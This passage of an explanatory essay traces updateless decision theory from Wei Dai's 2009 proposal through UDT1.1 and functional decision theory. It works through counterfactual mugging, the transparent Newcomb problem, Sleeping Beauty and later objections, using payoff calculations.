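|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the contents | $0 | $1,000 |
| Recomputes with a fresh 1% error | $990,000 | $10,990 |
| Revises the error, q = 50% | $990,000 | $10,990 |
| Revises the error, q = 90% | $916,667 | $84,250 |
| Revises the error, q = 99% | $500,000 | $500,500 |
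| Revises the error, q = 99.9% | $90,164 | $909,926 |

The exact threshold depends on which accidents can happen. If accidents could empty a full box but never fill an empty one, the agent would keep one-boxing until q reached about 99.999%.

With reversals, the agent's expectations about itself are also unstable. The surer it is that it will leave the $1,000, the more likely an accident becomes and the better two-boxing looks. If it is sure it will two-box, it sees no sign of an accident and calculates that it should one-box. With a full box, either expectation confirms itself. In his exchange with Drescher, Yudkowsky describes a similar problem. Someone must pick red or green after hearing that a simulation of him, given the same information, picked the wrong color and was shot. Whichever color he settles on, he can infer that the other was better. Yudkowsky thinks that problem should stay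 unsolvable, but the empty box has a best policy, which is to leave the $1,000.

That policy costs $1,000 in the one game out of a hundred that goes wrong and wins the million in the others. The bet has the same form as Nesov's, except that the chance of losing is 1% instead of 50%. An agent that knows an accident has happened is like an agent that knows the coin landed heads. Both know that the sacrifice is part of a good policy, but that they can no longer win the money that makes the policy good.

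TDT can set aside an observation to the extent that its own output helped produce what it observed. This is enough for the hitchhiker and the full box, but not for the coin or a known accident, because intervening on the output changes only what depends on it. An agent whose preferences and observations stay the same will pay after heads only if we change the probabilities it uses to compare its options.

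## Updateless decision theory: choosing without conditioning on what was seen

An agent that conditions on heads assigns zero probability to the tails branch, so no prize in that branch can affect its choice. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong on August 13, 2009, avoids this by leaving the probabilities unchanged. It treats the agent as a program, S, whose input X is a string containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and whose output Y is the agent's decision. S also carries a list of world-programs, each describing one way the universe might be, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. A world-program that contains the agent calls S when the agent decides, and also when a predictor simulates the agent.

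When S receives X, it considers each possible output Y and works out how the world-programs would run if S returned Y for that input. Every call to S with input X then gives Y, and so does any other subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. Working this out exactly is often impossible, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible runs. S returns the output that maximizes

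Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …),

where E1 is a possible run of the first world-program, E2 of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability of those runs if the output is Y, and U is their utility.

As in TDT, the agent S chooses the output of a computation. But in updateless decision theory (UDT), S uses its input X only to identify which of its responses it is choosing, and does not set any world's probability to zero. S may skip a world that never calls it with X and doesn't otherwise depend on its response to X, since that world adds the same amount to the value of every option. A world that X seems to rule out still counts if something in it depends on how S responds to X.

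Dai's program for counterfactual mugging has two equally likely runs, and the agent starts each with $100. In the heads run, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails run, S never receives that input, but a predictor works out what S would return for "heads" and adds $10,000 if S would pay. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. So S pays, even when its input is "heads". If the predictor errs equally often in both directions, S still pays if she is right more than 50.5% of the time (own calculation).

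An updateless agent can still behave as if it learns from what it sees. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the actual color. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's response to seeing a red ball affects its score only in the orderings that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is red too. Its best probability for a second red ball is therefore 4/9, the same as if it had updated. The two methods agree whenever a response matters only in worlds where the agent actually makes the observation, but they can disagree when somebody in another world predicts the response.

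### The transparent boxes as a program

The transparent Newcomb problem under the full-case rule fits the same format (own example):

```
def P(accident):
    fill = (Predict(S, "full") == "one-box")
    if accident:
        fill = not fill
    if fill:
        winnings = 1000000
        choice = S("full")
    else:
        winnings = 0
        choice = S("empty")
    if choice == "two-box":
        winnings += 1000
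```

The run with an accident is weighted 1% and the run without one 99%. Suppose S receives the input "full" and would two-box on "empty". The averages are then those in the earlier table, $990,010 if S returns "one-box" and $11,000 if it returns "two-box". S therefore returns "one-box" and leaves the $1,000, even though the other box is full.

A TDT agent reaches the same decision only if it recomputes the contents of a box it can see. UDT needs no such instruction, because S never takes the contents as given. S also uses the original 1% chance of an accident whatever it sees and whatever it expects itself to do, so it doesn't have to decide whether a full box makes an accident more likely.

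### From single responses to whole policies

The both-cases rule exposes a gap in this first version of the theory. Like a TDT agent, an agent that chooses its two responses separately may settle on one-boxing in both situations, which earns $990,000 on average, or on two-boxing in both, which earns $11,000. It can get stuck on two-boxing because changing either response alone lowers its average, to $10,990 if it one-boxes only when the box is full and to $10,010 if it one-boxes only when the box is empty.

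Dai's first version can avoid the worse policy if the mathematical intuition treats the two responses as linked, but the theory does not require this. In February 2010, Dai described a case in which linking them does not seem to help. A predictor copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without communicating. Each wins $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will match its choice, both options are worth nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both options are worth $10 and it may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and choose A too.

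Dai's revision, known as UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy before it looks at its input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that the worlds run as E if the agent implements f. It finds the best mapping, f*, and returns f*(X) when the input X arrives. In the transparent problem under the both-cases rule, the agent compares all four policies at once and one-boxes whether the box is full or empty.

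The policies "1 takes A, 2 takes B" and "1 takes B, 2 takes A" are equally good, so the two copies succeed only if they choose the same one. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points out that UDT1.1 therefore needs a fixed order of search, and doubts that humans could follow the theory. The search also grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two acts and twenty possible observations, there are 2^20 policies, which is more than a million.

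### What led to the theory

UDT handles transparent boxes well, but there is no sign that they inspired it. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's original problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but not the transparent version. Many other entries concern copies of an agent, or an agent's uncertainty about where or when it is. In the discussion below the list, Dai traces this interest to a 1997 post about how people should handle probabilities once minds can be copied.

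Sleeping Beauty, one of the puzzles on the list, shows why such questions might lead someone to stop updating. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. An updateless agent can choose its bets without settling that disagreement. Suppose Beauty can pay 40 cents at each waking for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she gains 60 cents on heads and loses 80 cents on tails, for an average loss of 10 cents. If the experimenters cancel the second ticket, she gains 10 cents on average by always buying (own calculation). The best policy depends on how the bets pay, and she can choose it without asking which waking this is.

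In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai named anthropic reasoning, which covers puzzles of this sort, as the original reason for thinking in an updateless direction. In the comments on the 2009 post, Dai says that the theory grew out of the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all mathematical structures exist, under which a decision can have only logical consequences. Dai had posted a similar idea in 2001, and credited Nesov with the suggestion not to update. Nesov replied that he had been advocating this for months and had designed counterfactual mugging to show where the idea works well.

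Yudkowsky's July 2009 post presented the lost coin toss as an open problem a month before Dai's post appeared. Dai's post does not mention the earlier one, but Yudkowsky made the connection in the comments, telling Dai, "you may have solved one of the open problems I named". Dai's stated reason for writing was that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, and the post combines ideas from the forum with a few of Dai's own. LessWrong's reference entry on TDT, last updated in February 2025, also says that Dai was responding to some of Yudkowsky's writing.

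### Does functional decision theory update?

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a common framework for this family of theories. According to LessWrong's entry, their paper leaves open whether an agent should update, and Dai declined their invitation to co-author it because it had moved toward CDT, while UDT was meant to be closer to EDT.

The paper's own formula is less neutral than this suggests. It gives the decision function a separate node for each possible observation. What the agent observes determines which node it sets, but the agent does not condition on the observation. In the transparent problem, an agent looking at a full box therefore still counts the outcomes in which the box is empty, and the paper's calculation gives the same averages as the program above. One displayed formula in this example conditions on the full box, as an updateful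 theory would, but this is probably a slip, since the calculation beneath it ignores the condition.

A clearer example is their blackmail case, in which a blackmailer can release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 and demands $1,000 not to. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts this of an agent who would refuse. An agent who would refuse therefore loses $900 on average, while one who would pay loses $1,000. The FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. Like UDT after a lost coin toss, it does not condition its choice on what it has learned.

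The charge of agnosticism still has some merit. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution already updated on past observations, but they give no rule for which observations belong in the model and which count as the current input. The distinction matters in counterfactual mugging, which is not among their nine dilemmas. Under their formula, the agent should pay if "heads" is the input but refuse if the model already contains the result.

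In two footnotes, they say they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The both-cases rule seems to be a counterexample, unless the predictor counts as a second agent. The paper's formula sets one response at a time, so it can leave the agent two-boxing in both situations.

### Accepting losses one can see

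An updateless agent sometimes accepts a certain loss to do better in a world it knows is not the actual one. The usual defense is that its policy does better on average, but examples with higher stakes make this harder to accept. In a case from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an agent must take the left or the right box and can see a live bomb in the left one. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box if it saw the bomb. If she had expected it to take the left box, she would have kept that box empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT and UDT both recommend taking the left box.

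In the usual version of the case, taking the right box costs $100, so the policy of going left is better for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But this depends heavily on the stated error rate. An agent that began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that the bomb would be there regardless would go right if it valued its life at more than $100 million (own calculations). Some of the horror of the example may come from readers who sensibly keep such suspicions. The rest comes from the old disagreement about whether to judge acts or policies, which a larger loss does not settle.

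Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a predictor who returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same lost toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that pays when it loses. UDT recommends paying forever, because by the original odds each week's request is as good a deal as the first. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week. This is an intuition and not an argument, since nothing relevant has changed since the first week, but it suggests that few people would keep deciding by the original odds forever, regardless of what they have since learned.

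Yudkowsky had a related worry in 2009. Suppose one person wakes in a red room however a coin lands, but if it lands heads, an enormous number of copies of that person also wake in green rooms. Someone who wakes in a red room might think tails almost certain, since after heads they would very probably have woken in a green one. A UDT agent acts as though the chance of tails were still 50%, because its response to a red room affects one person either way. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", but thought it might have to be accepted.

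### The prior, and learning which problem one faces

The decision also depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with. Demski's example is Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If an agent following UDT gives this world enough weight in its prior, it will refuse Nesov's $100 request on Earth, even once it is obvious that it lives on Earth. A one-in-a-million probability of Lizard World is enough if the lizards' reward is above roughly $5 billion, assuming the agent is sure to face Nesov's offer on Earth (own calculation).

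Descriptions of decision problems can rule out lizards by stipulating that the agent's prior matches the problem. A real agent has to find out what problem it is in, so it must start with a broad prior that includes many strange worlds. If it never discounts those worlds, their imagined rewards can keep distorting its choices. Demski concludes that UDT's success with counterfactual mugging is "somewhat imaginary" until someone explains how an agent could learn that it faces one.

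He considers a compromise in which the agent applies UDT with probabilities updated on its evidence up to some past date, and this date keeps moving forward. The agent would eventually stop paying for an old toss, but it might still pay when a new toss went against it if the date lagged far enough behind. He does not claim that rationality requires this, and leaves open whether some prior could make ordinary UDT learn in the same way.

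One objection to the compromise is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would keep its own design either, since it might notice that its prior was poor and change itself. His *Understanding Trust* argues that one generally cannot show that a single desirable property will survive self-modification without describing the whole agent. The compromise still has a drawback, because before any particular toss the agent would prefer never to update on the result.

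### Dai's later doubts

By 2023, Dai was unsure whether UDT was "even on the right track" and listed seven open problems. One is that UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, but people seem to care especially about themselves, here and now, and it is unclear how the theory should represent this. Another involves a population in which most members follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. When random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the majority cooperate because they are probably facing one another, while the CDT followers defect and earn more. One reader replied that being mistaken for someone whose choices match other people's is always an advantage, and that this is not a special problem for UDT.

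Mathematical facts are harder to handle than coin tosses. Suppose the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Martín Soto, whom a participant quotes in the thread on metaphysics, explains that the predictor can simulate the agent after a different coin toss just by giving it a different observation. But if she tells the simulated agent that an odd digit is even, it may calculate the digit and find that she is wrong. She would have to alter part of its calculation too, and nobody has a principled way to say which part. Dai's 2009 post already listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem and left it to the mathematical intuition.

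Some researchers are more hopeful. Vanessa Kosoy said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody had fully formalized UDT, but that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include an exact description of the world, essentially solves Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. A respondent to Dai's 2023 post similarly argued that work on infra-Bayesianism supports the intuition behind UDT, even if the early formal versions were wrong. The respondent considered the choice of prior subjective, since no prior does best in every universe. Dai replied that most of the problems were still wide open, and that a subjective or arbitrary prior would be an unsatisfying answer.
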